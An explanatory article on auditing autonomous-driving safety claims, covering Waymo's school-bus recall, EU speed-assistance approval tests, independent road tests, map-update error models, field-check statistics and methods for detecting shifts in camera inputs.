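Waymo introduced a fault of this kind on August 20, 2025, in a software release with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. When a US school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm, and other drivers must stop and wait. Waymo's cars had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. Some cars running the new release stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while the arm was still out.

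Waymo gave this explanation in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The feature already existed, but according to Waymo the fault appeared only with the August release, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. Waymo's approval process for that release missed the fault.

The first known case was on September 22. That day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street and turned left around a stopped bus, passing close to the children getting off, according to a later NHTSA request for information. The agency opened an investigation on October 17 after media reports about the incident (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By then, Waymo's engineers had noticed that its cars were passing buses more often, and they traced the cause that month. The company installed a fix between November 5 and November 17.

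School buses in Austin carry cameras that record vehicles passing the extended arm. By late November, the school district had used them to document 19 violations by Waymo cars. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of these happened after Waymo wrote on November 5 that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, because the rollout continued until November 17. But district officials counted at least three violations after that date, according to The Washington Times (2025).

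On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would keep its cars off the road at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request, a spokesperson told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). On December 10, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the November software, so the recall did not change how they drove.

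*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 violations by late January 2026, nine of them after Waymo's letter. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of Atlanta's came before the August release, that release can't have been the only cause.

One of the January cases had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo car in Austin on January 12. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended arms. The November fix stopped cars from moving off to clear the way for a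 bus, so it could not have corrected the worker's mistake. A change in the training or workload of remote staff can therefore alter the safety of a driverless-taxi service even when the software version stays the same.

The safety board opened its investigation on January 23 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months. The board can recommend changes but can't order them. In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its own investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a completed recall fixed the problem. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

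Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that period was also much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while about nine months of school had passed since. If there were 40 incidents before and 60 after, the monthly number would have fallen by about two thirds, so the fix would have helped a great deal even though 60 illegal passes followed it. Outsiders can't calculate the actual monthly rates because NHTSA's filing marks the totals as confidential, according to the blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

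Waymo's statement needs the same care, because the months since March include the summer holidays and a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it and issues a ticket. Still, Austin recorded at least four violations in the two months after the update. At that rate, there would have been about ten in five months of school, so no actual violations in that time would be good evidence of improvement.

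Waymo also says its cars handle school buses better than people do. Human drivers do perform poorly. Five of the six vehicles that passed the Austin bus on January 12 had human drivers, and Waymo put the district's human violations at more than 10,000 a year. But people also drive past far more buses than Waymo's cars do, so the comparison should use violations per encounter. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, and it could publish the exact number alongside its violations.

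None of the known violations caused a collision, so Waymo's crash rate includes none of them. By contrast, the rate should include a January 23 crash in Santa Monica, when a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV. The faulty release could have had an excellent crash record during its two months of use. To detect this kind of fault, an auditor has to count violations as well as crashes, separately for each release.

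### Floods, freeways and new cities

Two recalls in 2026 concerned conditions that are rare in Waymo's record or missing from it. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of May 11, covers the flooded-road recall mentioned earlier. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers a June recall of 3,871 vehicles.

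The 82% claim covers only surface streets, so the freeway fault falls outside it. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for firm statistics and plans to report them separately when it has more. Waymo is right to separate them, because human drivers crash less often on freeways and a fleet therefore needs more miles there to show an advantage. Freeway crashes can also be far worse, since a car at 65 miles per hour has almost five times the kinetic energy it has at 30. Until Waymo publishes freeway results, passengers have no crash statistics for the freeway part of a trip.

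New cities also change the operating domain. Waymo had opened to the public in ten US cities by early 2026, according to Liu and colleagues, but its comparison covers five. Some evidence suggests that its record carries over to new cities. In Atlanta, which has the fewest miles of the five, Waymo's injury-crash rate is 0.81 per million miles, within the range of the other four. However, Waymo notes that none of the cities in its data gets much snow, so the record doesn't show how its cars would perform in a northern winter. It is also a poor guide to London, where Waymo plans to operate and traffic drives on the left.

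Two million miles in a new city would probably be enough for a first check on injury crashes. If human drivers there have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the average in Waymo's comparison, they would have between seven and eight over that distance, on average. Two or fewer for Waymo's cars would be clear evidence that their rate is lower, and at their usual rate of 0.67 per million miles, they would have an 85% chance of that result. A comparison of serious injuries needs at least 14 million miles, and Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million in Atlanta by the end of June.

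## Traffic signs, speed limits and out-of-date maps

An auditor needs data from millions of miles of driving to compare injury crashes, but a few hundred dashboard readings can show how often a car gets the speed limit wrong. The auditor can check each reading immediately against the roadside sign or the law that sets the limit. These checks are necessary because speed-limit errors, like Waymo's illegal passing of school buses, rarely show up in crash counts.

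Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) has been compulsory in new cars in the European Union since July 2024. It works out the speed limit from signs, a map or both, and if the driver exceeds that limit, it either warns them or holds the car back. A driverless car also has to work out the limit, but it has no driver to notice a mistake.

### From the sign to the dashboard

A system with a camera and a map goes through five steps:

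1. Software searches the camera images for anything that looks like a traffic sign.
2. It classifies the sign, for example as a 30 and not an 80.
3. It judges whether the sign applies to this car, in this lane, at this time. A 50 sign on a motorway exit doesn't apply to cars that stay on the motorway, and a limit for wet weather doesn't apply on a dry day.
4. Satellite positioning places the car on a road in the digital map, which has a stored limit for that road. The map can also supply limits that no sign shows as a number, such as the default limit in a town.
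5. If the sign and the map disagree, a fixed rule decides between them.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which contains the detailed rules for ISA, states in its preamble that numbered signs on the road should always take precedence over other information in the vehicle. This is clearly right for roadworks, because a map updated once a year can't show a sign that workers put up this morning.

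For permanent signs, whether the camera or the map is the better source depends on the map's age. Suppose the camera gets 1% of speed limits wrong and an old map gets 6% wrong, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the camera is right about 86% of the time. If the map is fresh and only 0.5% of its limits are wrong, the camera is right in only about a third of disagreements.

The priority rule also does nothing where there is no sign to read.

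| Situation | Camera | Map | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New permanent sign | Reads it | Has the old limit | A car that joins the road beyond the sign shows the old limit |
| Temporary sign at roadworks | Reads it, but may miss the sign that ends the limit | Has the normal limit | The car keeps the low limit too long, or goes back to the normal one too early |
| Sign behind a tree or a lorry | Sees nothing | Has the right limit if it is up to date | A car without a map keeps the previous limit |
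| Sign removed for good | Sees nothing | Has the old limit | The car shows a limit that no longer exists |
| New type of sign | Ignores it or takes it for another | May have the right limit | The misreading overrides a correct map |

A sign's removal is the hardest change for a car to detect. When the camera detects no sign, the authorities may have taken it down, a parked van may be blocking it, or it may be a little further on.

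### How quickly a map goes wrong

The following model is an illustration, and its rate of change is invented. Assume that a share *r* of all speed limits changes each month, at random, and that no limit changes back. A map with data *t* months old then has the wrong limit for this share of roads:

$$w(t) = 1 - (1 - r)^t$$

If 1% of speed limits change each month and the supplier updates the map once a year, about 11% of the map's limits are wrong just before an update. The average over the year is about 6%, roughly half the maximum, because the errors build up almost steadily.

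| Age of the map data | 1% of limits change each month | 0.1% of limits change each month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0% wrong | 0.3% wrong |
| 12 months | 11.4% wrong | 1.2% wrong |
| 7 years | 57% wrong | 8.1% wrong |

Map data are also older than the date of the update, because the supplier needs time to collect and publish them. If that takes three months and speed limits change at the 1% rate, a map updated yearly has 3% of its limits wrong just after an update and 14% wrong just before the next one.

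In the model, speed limits change at a steady rate, but governments sometimes change many at once. In September 2023, Wales cut the default limit on most built-up streets from 30 to 20 mph. A map that was correct the day before was then wrong on every affected street. If such a change covers 30% of the limits that drivers meet, and owners install yearly updates on dates spread evenly over the calendar, half of the cars will still have 30% of their limits wrong six months later.

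A camera helps on streets where workers have put up a 20 sign, a familiar sign that has become more common (label shift). But a default limit applies wherever no sign sets another one. A street without a speed sign looks the same as it did before the change, but its correct limit is different (concept shift). A national change is easier to prepare for than scattered local ones because its date is public. A map supplier can prepare the new default in advance, although it still has to find each street where the council kept the old limit.

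### The European road test

A car model needs official approval before manufacturers can sell it in the EU. The European Commission's amended *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2023) includes two tests of whether a car identifies the correct speed limit.

The first test uses at least three numbered signs whose positions are missing from the car's map. The car must show each new limit within two seconds of passing the sign. This directly tests the case where the road is newer than the map, but the test is easy because the signs must be undamaged and in plain view for at least a second, and the weather must be clear.

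In the second test, the car drives 400 km on public roads, following a route that the manufacturer, the test laboratory and the approval authority agree on in advance. Urban roads, rural roads and motorways (or similar roads) each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance is in darkness. The laboratory may stop after 300 km if the score has settled. The car passes if it has the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each type of road.

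Much of what makes real roads difficult doesn't count towards this score. The laboratory leaves out stretches where the sign is partly hidden, turned the wrong way, missing, or so ambiguous that a driver new to the road would be unsure. It also leaves out types of sign introduced in the previous 12 months and signs whose meaning the country changed in that time, such as a town sign with a new default limit. If an EU country did what Wales did, a car tested during the following year could ignore the new default on entering a town without losing marks.

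The exclusions also favour the manufacturer, because it can ask the laboratory to count an excluded stretch if the car got it right. Suppose 40 km of a 400 km route are excluded and the car is right for 322 of the other 360 km, so it fails with a score of 89.4%. If the car was also right on 30 of the excluded kilometres and the laboratory agrees to add them, the score becomes 352 out of 390, or 90.3%, and the car passes, although it was right for only 88% of the whole route.

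Some of these exclusions are defensible. The preamble describes ISA as a best-effort aid that need not be better than an average person at working out the speed limit, and it would be unreasonable to fail a camera for not reading a missing sign. But in these cases the driver still gets the wrong limit. A pass shows that the equipment can read good signs, and an auditor shouldn't quote it as the share of real driving for which the system shows the right limit.

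The official answers can also differ from the law. The regulation includes a catalogue that gives the expected reading for every sign in each country. For the Belgian sign at the entrance to a built-up area, the expected reading is 50 km/h, though a car that can identify its region may use 30 where that is the legal limit. The test still counts 50 as correct there because it matches the catalogue. Parts of the catalogue also go out of date, and its Czech section contains motorway signs that were valid only until the end of 2025.

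### Fourteen years of upkeep

For at least 14 years after building the car, the manufacturer must keep the system as reliable as the road test requires. If the system uses a map, the manufacturer must offer updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years and for a reasonable fee after that. The map's version must be easy to check.

This is an unusually long duty, and yearly updates, the minimum required, may not be enough to meet it. If 1% of limits changed each month, as in the illustration, a car that relied entirely on its map would drop below 90% after about ten and a half months, even if it made no other mistakes. An owner who stopped updating when the free period ended would have 57% of limits wrong by the fourteenth year. At 0.1% a month, only 8% would be wrong, which is still within the threshold, so the outcome depends heavily on the real rate of change.

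The rules also don't give anyone a routine way to measure whether the car still meets the standard. Periodic vehicle inspections can check the warning light and the integrity of the software, but they don't repeat the test drive. When authorities test cars already on the market, they must consider the most recent updates available. This is fair to the manufacturer, which can't force owners to install updates, but the results reflect the newest map rather than the one in an ordinary owner's car.

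Starting in July 2024, manufacturers also had to send the authorities data from real driving every six months for two years. The data cover how often drivers switch the system off and how often they override the limit it shows, but not how often that limit was wrong. A high switch-off rate could therefore mean that the system makes mistakes or that drivers dislike being told to slow down.

### What independent road tests found

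In June 2026, the UK vehicle-testing organisation Thatcham Research published results from driving three cars for a little over 4,500 miles. Thatcham scored each car by distance, as the EU test does, and by whether the car showed the right limit each time the limit changed (Awan, 2026, *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*). Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results for all three cars.

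| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The two scores differ because limits change most often on short stretches. Imagine a 50 km drive with 45 km of motorway under a single limit and 5 km of town streets with nine limits. A car that reads the motorway sign and gets every limit in town wrong scores 90% by distance but only 10% by changes. (It would still fail the EU test, because of the 80% minimum on urban roads.)

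A car can also show the wrong limit at first and then correct it. Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. A car that took three seconds would presumably fail at that change, although at 30 mph it would be only 40 metres past the sign. The change-based score therefore overstates how long drivers see a wrong limit, but it is a good measure of how often the system annoys them. Thatcham mainly worries that annoyed drivers will switch the system off.

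Auto Express mixes up the two measures when it writes that cars show the wrong limit "as much as a quarter of the time". The MG was wrong at about a quarter of the changes, but for less than 9% of the distance.

Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data were poorer, and with LED signs, which flicker on camera. Because of this flicker, the EU catalogue calls for LED signs to refresh at least 1,000 times a second, but older signs may refresh more slowly.

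Al-Ani also pointed out that the size of an error matters. The Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph, while the BMW made fewer but much larger ones. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that don't exist on UK public roads, including 5, 15 and 100 mph. Some of the low ones may have been correct readings of signs on private land, in which case the car misjudged where the sign applied, but that wouldn't explain 100 mph. Al-Ani suggested filtering out limits that a country doesn't use, which would be easy but wouldn't catch a 30 misread as an 80 in a country that has both.

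Euro NCAP, an independent body that gives cars safety ratings, describes the MG ZS Hybrid as combining map limits with live camera input. If the MG in Thatcham's test worked the same way, the combination that the EU considers most reliable produced the worst result. Thatcham tested only three cars, on British roads in 2026. The press reports don't include the software or map versions or the number of limit changes, so nobody can use them to calculate a margin of error or tell whether an update has since fixed the problems.

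### Euro NCAP's longer drive

Euro NCAP used to check speed-limit displays on a mixed drive of about 60 miles and on a test track. According to Autocar, it rated the speed assistance of both the MG and the BMW's model family as "adequate", but Thatcham later found a gap of 16 percentage points between the MG and the BMW where the speed limit changed. Euro NCAP's separate assisted-driving grades don't isolate speed-limit detection, which is only one part of a broader score, according to its *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems*.

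The current test, set out in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), is much longer, with at least 2,000 km on public roads in three to five countries and at least 10% of the distance at night. It awards two points for accuracy by distance and two for accuracy where the limit changes. A car needs more than 80% by distance, compared with the EU's 90%. The lower threshold isn't necessarily more lenient, because Euro NCAP divides by the total distance driven and its formula has no list of exclusions comparable to the EU's.

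The threshold for changes is harder to interpret. Euro NCAP (2024) set it at 80% in a draft, while the July 2026 version gives it as "80 -10%". If that means an allowance of ten percentage points, the MG's 74.3% would earn the points under the current version but not under the draft. The change-based score counts only the kinds of limit that the manufacturer claims its system can handle. A manufacturer can therefore avoid losing marks on roadworks by not claiming that its system reads roadworks signs, although the car would then lose the separate points for those signs.

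At least 60% of the distance in each country is on highways and no more than 10% is on urban roads, so a car that was wrong on every urban kilometre could still score 90% by distance. That score might be good enough for a sales representative who spends the day on highways, but not for a driverless taxi in a city centre.

Euro NCAP rewards up-to-date maps, giving a car two points if it streams speed limits while driving and one if it receives over-the-air updates at least every three months. In the illustration above, moving from yearly to quarterly updates cuts the worst error from 11% to 3%.

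In the United States, IIHS's draft *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026) rates systems on whether they are on when the car starts, how they display the speed limit and how they warn the driver. These criteria are sensible, but a good rating wouldn't show that a system has the correct limits for today's roads.

### Why a high score on old photographs isn't enough

Developers often test sign readers on a fixed collection of labelled photographs, like the imaginary car maker's 10,000 pictures from 2024. If each picture shows one sign, already cut out of the street scene, the test covers only classification, the second of the five steps. If a system finds 97% of signs, classifies 98.5% of those correctly and then judges correctly 95% of the time whether the sign applies, it gets all three steps right for about 91% of signs. The map and the rule for conflicts can then raise or lower that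 figure.

The 2024 photographs also can't include a type of sign introduced in 2025. An auditor can reweight old results to match today's mix of signs, but reweighting can't produce a result for a type of sign that isn't in the collection. If developers have compared many versions of their software on the same photographs, they will have chosen the version that scored best on them, so its score will slightly overstate its performance even on other signs from 2024.

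Results on single pictures can also overstate how vulnerable a sign reader is. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) was the first large-scale measurement of how commercial sign readers respond to deliberately altered or fake signs. It reports that these products commonly remember a detected sign until the car passes the sign's position. An attack that works on the recognition software alone may therefore fail against the complete product.

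This kind of memory also matters for ordinary errors. Suppose the software misses a sign in 30% of images, and the car takes ten images as it approaches. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the sign in all ten would be less than one in 100,000, but it could be far higher when a branch hides the sign in every image. Memory can also preserve a mistake. If the software detects a nonexistent sign in one image out of 1,000, it has about a 2% chance of doing so at least once in 20 images. The error rate per image is therefore a poor guide to the error rate per sign, which is what the driver experiences.

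### Detecting that a map is wrong

A car can compare its map with what its sensors show instead of waiting for the next update. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) introduced the first public dataset of real map changes for this purpose. Lambert and Hays searched thousands of hours of driving by the driverless-car developer Argo AI and assembled 1,043 short recordings from six US cities. More than 200 of the recordings contain a real change.

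They looked at lane markings and pedestrian crossings, not signs, but their figures give some idea of how fast streets change. They divided each city into squares of 30 by 30 metres and counted how many had changed within five months. Nearly 7 in 1,000 had changed in Pittsburgh and 0.7 in 1,000 in Palo Alto, which comes to about 1.6% and 0.2% over a year. With this tenfold difference, the same update schedule can be adequate in one city and too slow in another. Both rates are well below the 1% a month in the illustration, though a speed limit usually covers many squares and the count leaves out temporary changes such as roadworks.

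Lambert and Hays estimate that any given square on a car's route has about a 0.0055% chance of having changed, so a car would still cross a changed square roughly every 340 miles.

Such a low rate makes false alarms a serious problem. If a detector correctly identified 99% of changed squares and 99% of unchanged ones, only about one in 180 of its alarms would be real. If the supplier waited until three cars had independently reported the same change, about 98% of the changes confirmed this way would be real. In practice, the same parked lorry could block all three cars' views and lead them to make the same mistake. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that detection during a single drive can report false changes because the car sees the road from a limited viewpoint. The survey also mentions research that uses dashcam videos to find changed traffic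 signs, which is closer to what is needed for speed limits.

Real changes are so scarce that Lambert and Hays trained their detectors on maps they had altered artificially. The detectors also worked on real changes, but there was a considerable gap between the artificial and real cases. *Mind the map! Accounting for existing map information when estimating online HDMaps* (2023) adds that the dataset records whether the map still fits the road but not what the corrected map should be. A system trained on such data might notice that a speed limit is out of date without knowing the new one.

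Newer work still has few real cases to test on. *RTMap* (2025) tests its detector on the real changes from the 2021 dataset and reports accuracy separately for changed and unchanged places. Separate reporting is the right choice because a detector that never raised an alarm would be correct for more than 99.99% of squares. *SceneEdited* (2025) covers whole cities. It makes up-to-date 3D scenes out of date by removing some objects and inserting others from a library of more than 1,000. This produces many examples with exact labels, but the researchers choose what changes, so a detector that scores well on them still needs to be checked on the road, as does one that scores well on old photographs.

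### A field check

An auditor can test a claim such as "the car shows the wrong limit on fewer than 1% of roads" by checking a random sample of places. The auditor should draw the sample from the highway authority's list of roads, because any new roads missing from the car's map would also be missing from a sample based on that map. Sampling in proportion to traffic is usually best for a safety claim, since it measures the share of driving done where the car shows the wrong limit. Sampling in proportion to road length measures the share of the network with wrong limits, however little traffic those roads carry.

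At each place, one person drives past in the normal direction of traffic and records the limit the car displays, the time, the lane, and the software and map versions. A second person, who hasn't seen the display, establishes the true limit from the signs and the authority's legal order. The legal order matters most where a sign is missing or hidden. Those places should stay in the sample but be counted separately, so that readers can see the result with and without them. The second person's work needs care, because if 1% of the true limits were recorded wrongly, a perfect car would appear to make about three errors in 300 checks.

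As with crash-free miles, finding no errors in 300 independent checks supports an error rate below 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. If the checks turn up any errors, that upper limit is higher.

| Errors in 300 checks | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 9 | 5.2% |

These limits hold only if the checks are independent, and 300 checks along ten routes are not, because neighbouring roads often share the same map error. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of checks by a design effect of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of checks per route and *ρ* measures how alike the results on one route are. With 30 checks per route and a *ρ* of 0.1, the 300 checks count as only about 77 independent ones, and a clean result supports a rate below 3.9% instead of 1%. The same problem affects official test drives, however long they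 are. Euro NCAP (2025) says in its protocol for trucks that the test is meant to independently confirm the manufacturer's evidence, not to provide statistically significant evidence across Europe.

A random sample of places gives the auditor little information about errors where the limit changes, which is where Thatcham found the most. The auditor could measure these with a second sample, drawn from a list of such places. The auditor should also record whether each wrong limit was too high or too low, and by how much, because showing 60 in a 30 zone is more dangerous than showing 30 in a 60 zone, unless the car brakes hard in response to the lower limit.

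The best cars to test are borrowed from ordinary owners, with whatever map is already installed. A car fresh from the manufacturer will probably have the latest map, so the result would apply only to owners who keep their maps updated. The result should also include the date of the check, because speed limits change. If a car relies on its map and 0.5% of limits change each month, a check that found no errors in March and supported an error rate below 1% would support only a rate below about 4% by September, unless the owner has updated the map.

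## Detecting that the inputs have changed

Checking 300 places by hand takes days, and someone has to do it again when the roads change. A fleet's cameras photograph thousands of signs a day, and these images can show whether the signs, streets or weather the cars encounter have changed since the original test. That helps an auditor decide when to repeat the field check, which is still needed to measure how often the sign reader is wrong because the fleet's images are unlabelled.

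### From images to an alarm

A monitor compares recent images with a reference sample, ideally the images from the test that supports the claim. The reference sample should cover every season and time of day that the claim covers. If it contains only images from July, the monitor will raise an alarm every winter.

A photograph has millions of pixel values, so the monitor first reduces each image to a few features. These can be simple properties such as brightness, contrast and blur, which *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) combines with the weather, the type of scene and the time of day. They can also come from inside a neural network. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses the numbers a network produces from aerial images just before its final classification step.

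Next, the monitor measures how far the new values of a feature have moved from the old ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic does this with a single number. Let $F_{\text{old}}(z)$ be the share of reference images in which the feature is *z* or less, and $F_{\text{new}}(z)$ the same share for recent images. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \max_z \left| F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z) \right|$$

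For the speed-limit signs whose red rings fade in the sun, the feature could be the redness of the ring on a scale from 0 to 1. If 20% of the reference images and 29% of this month's images score 0.4 or less, and no other cutoff gives a larger gap, then *D* is 0.09.

Two samples from identical streets would also differ a little by chance, so the monitor needs a threshold. With *n* old and *m* new images, and no real change, *D* exceeds the following value with probability *α*:

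$$D_\alpha \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\,\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

The threshold is 0.061 for 1,000 images on each side and an *α* of 5%, so the faded signs trigger an alarm. With 100 images on each side, the threshold would be 0.19, and the monitor would miss the faded signs. With 100,000, it would be 0.006, and the monitor would raise alarms about differences too small to matter.

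The KS statistic handles one feature at a time. Another common measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares all the features together. It adds the average similarity between pairs of old images to the average similarity between pairs of new ones, then subtracts twice the average similarity between an old image and a new one. The result is close to zero if nothing has changed. To find a threshold, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the old and new images together and records how large the result gets by chance.

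### Training a classifier to tell old from new

An analyst can also detect changed inputs with a classifier instead of a distance measure. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, promoted this approach when few people used it. The analyst mixes equal numbers of old and new images, trains a classifier on half of them to tell which are new, and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier will be right about half the time. On 1,000 test images, it would score above 52.6% by luck only one time in twenty.

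The accuracy also gives a minimum for the size of the change. If the classifier is right 60% of the time, at least 20% of the new images (twice the accuracy, minus one) would have to change for the two sets to match. A person can inspect the images that the classifier most confidently labels as new. The main drawback, as *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out, is that the test can't use the whole sample to measure the difference, so it works poorly on small collections.

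### How much the detectors catch

The best-known comparison of these methods is by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*. They used two standard collections of tiny pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals. They altered the test images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating and shifting the pictures, or removing many examples of one digit. They altered 10%, 50% or all of the images, ran each detector on samples of 10 to 10,000 images, and counted how often it detected a change at the 5% significance level.

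| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on an image classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best-performing method suits sign readers because they usually already produce a probability for each possible sign, such as 94% for "30" and 5% for "80". But it needs many images to detect a change that affects only some of them. With 100 images, it detected 64% of the changes that affected every image and 25% of those that affected a tenth of the images. The researchers also made most of the changes themselves, on pictures far simpler than street scenes.

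Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) used real street scenes in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They judged each image separately by how well it fitted a model of the reference images, and set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar scenes. One of their best detectors failed to flag 2% of night scenes, 4% of snow scenes, 8% of fog scenes and 35% of rain scenes. It flagged every image with artificial raindrops on the lens, so it seems to react more to drops on the lens than to a wet street.

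A detector with that threshold still flags 5% of ordinary images, or 180 an hour at one image per second. An auditor should therefore track the share of flagged images rather than react to each one.

Keser and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar images cause more errors. They took a network trained to outline objects in Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes, and ran it on images of streets in India. Its score rose from 43.6 to 49.4 out of 100 when they kept only the quarter of images most like the training data. Unfamiliar images seem to be harder for the network, but the link is weak, since discarding three quarters of the images raised the score by less than six points.

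In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), Lu, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi applied the classifier test to real road tests. They used about 177,000 recordings, each 10 to 15 seconds long, in which another road user cut in. The recordings contain the vehicles' positions and speeds, not images. Each comparison used a single software version, so that differences would mostly come from the traffic.

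The classifier was right 53.3% of the time when telling apart weeks in the same region, and 66.5% of the time when telling apart regions in the same week. By the rule above, at least 7% of the scenes differed between weeks and 33% between regions. This is a good reason to treat a new city as a bigger test of a safety claim than a few more weeks in one already tested, although small weekly changes could add up over a year.

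Lu and colleagues also looked for the scenes behind the weekly differences. They found more large vehicles cutting in, temporary road alterations that made the cars slow down, and more U-turns. The extra U-turns came from a change in the test routes, so they did not reflect a change in traffic.

### Fifty features, every day

A monitor that tests 50 features every day at the 5% level will raise 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day on average, even if the inputs never change. If the features are independent, only 8% of days will pass without a false alarm, and people soon stop reading the alarms.

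The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. It works even if the features are related, as brightness and contrast usually are. The table shows how much it reduces the sensitivity of KS tests with 1,000 images in each sample.

| Correction | Level for each test | Gap needed for an alarm | False alarms expected in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
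| None | 5% | 0.061 | About 910 |
| For 50 features | 0.1% | 0.087 | About 18 |
| For 50 features on 365 days | 0.00027% | 0.116 | 0.05 |

The 0.09 gap for the faded signs would still trigger an alarm after the correction for 50 features, but not after the correction for a year of daily tests.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of daily checks on census records in which nothing changed. The population stability index, a popular industry measure that compares two histograms, raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, but on fewer than two days when each had 200. The likely reason is that its alarm threshold is fixed at 0.2 regardless of sample size. With 50 records and ten histogram bars, chance alone produces an average value of about 0.18.

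Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced the other tests' false alarms, but the paper's tables list the same counts with and without it. These counts are close to zero, whereas 14 uncorrected KS tests a day should have raised an alarm on about half of the days. The software probably applied a correction both times, so the experiment can't show what the correction does.

Larger samples make a monitor more sensitive without raising more false alarms, but they take longer to collect. With 7,000 images in each of the two samples instead of 1,000, a gap of only 0.033 is enough to trigger an alarm after correcting for 50 features. A fleet that photographs 1,000 signs a day would need a week to collect 7,000 images, and a change late in the week would barely show in that week's sample.

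*BLAST* (2025) illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and delay with images of a street. One standard statistic rose only gradually after the scene changed, while another had already risen considerably before the change. Requiring several detectors to agree also reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026), a system that waited for three detectors took about ten minutes to notice a change. That delay hardly matters to an auditor deciding whether a claim is out of date, but it is far too long for a moving car with a failing camera.

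### A monitor with no end date

The correction for 365 days assumes that monitoring stops after a year. If the monitor keeps running at any fixed level, it will eventually raise a false alarm. Test martingales avoid this by treating monitoring as a series of fair bets that something has changed.

Imagine a monitor that starts with one dollar and stakes it on every new image. If the image is among the most unusual 10% by the standard of the reference sample, the money doubles. Otherwise it shrinks to eight ninths. When nothing has changed, the average result of a bet is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the monitor can't expect to gain. A rule called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that its wealth $W_t$ ever becomes large:

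$$P\left(W_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at any time } t\right) \le \alpha$$

If the alarm goes off at 20 dollars, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%, however often anyone checks the monitor. If 30% of images become that unusual, the money grows by about 13% per image and typically reaches 20 dollars after 24 images.

This simple bet works badly if the change comes late. After 1,000 ordinary images, the monitor has typically lost nearly all its money, so it needs about 316 images after the change to reach 20 dollars, roughly 13 times as many as a fresh monitor needs.

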